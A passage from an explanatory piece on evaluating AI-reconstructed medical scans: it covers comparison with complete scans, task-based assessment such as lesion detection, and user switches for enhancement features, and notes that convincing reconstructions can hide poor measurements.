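Hospitals can also test a method on patients who have had both a fast scan and a complete one. Kc and colleagues designed their patch measure for this. It shows experts where to look, but it cannot check a scan that has no complete version. Mai and colleagues recommend judging reconstructions by whether a reader can still perform a specific diagnostic task, such as finding a small lesion. A computer model of a reader could make some of these judgments, but none of the 263 studies they reviewed had used one.

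Labels and switches leave the decision to the user. Samsung's moon enhancement can be turned off, and *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) gives the example of a radiologist who turns off smoothing after noticing that it has blurred a lesion. But the radiologist has to suspect a problem first, and a convincing reconstruction can make poor measurements look more reliable than they are.
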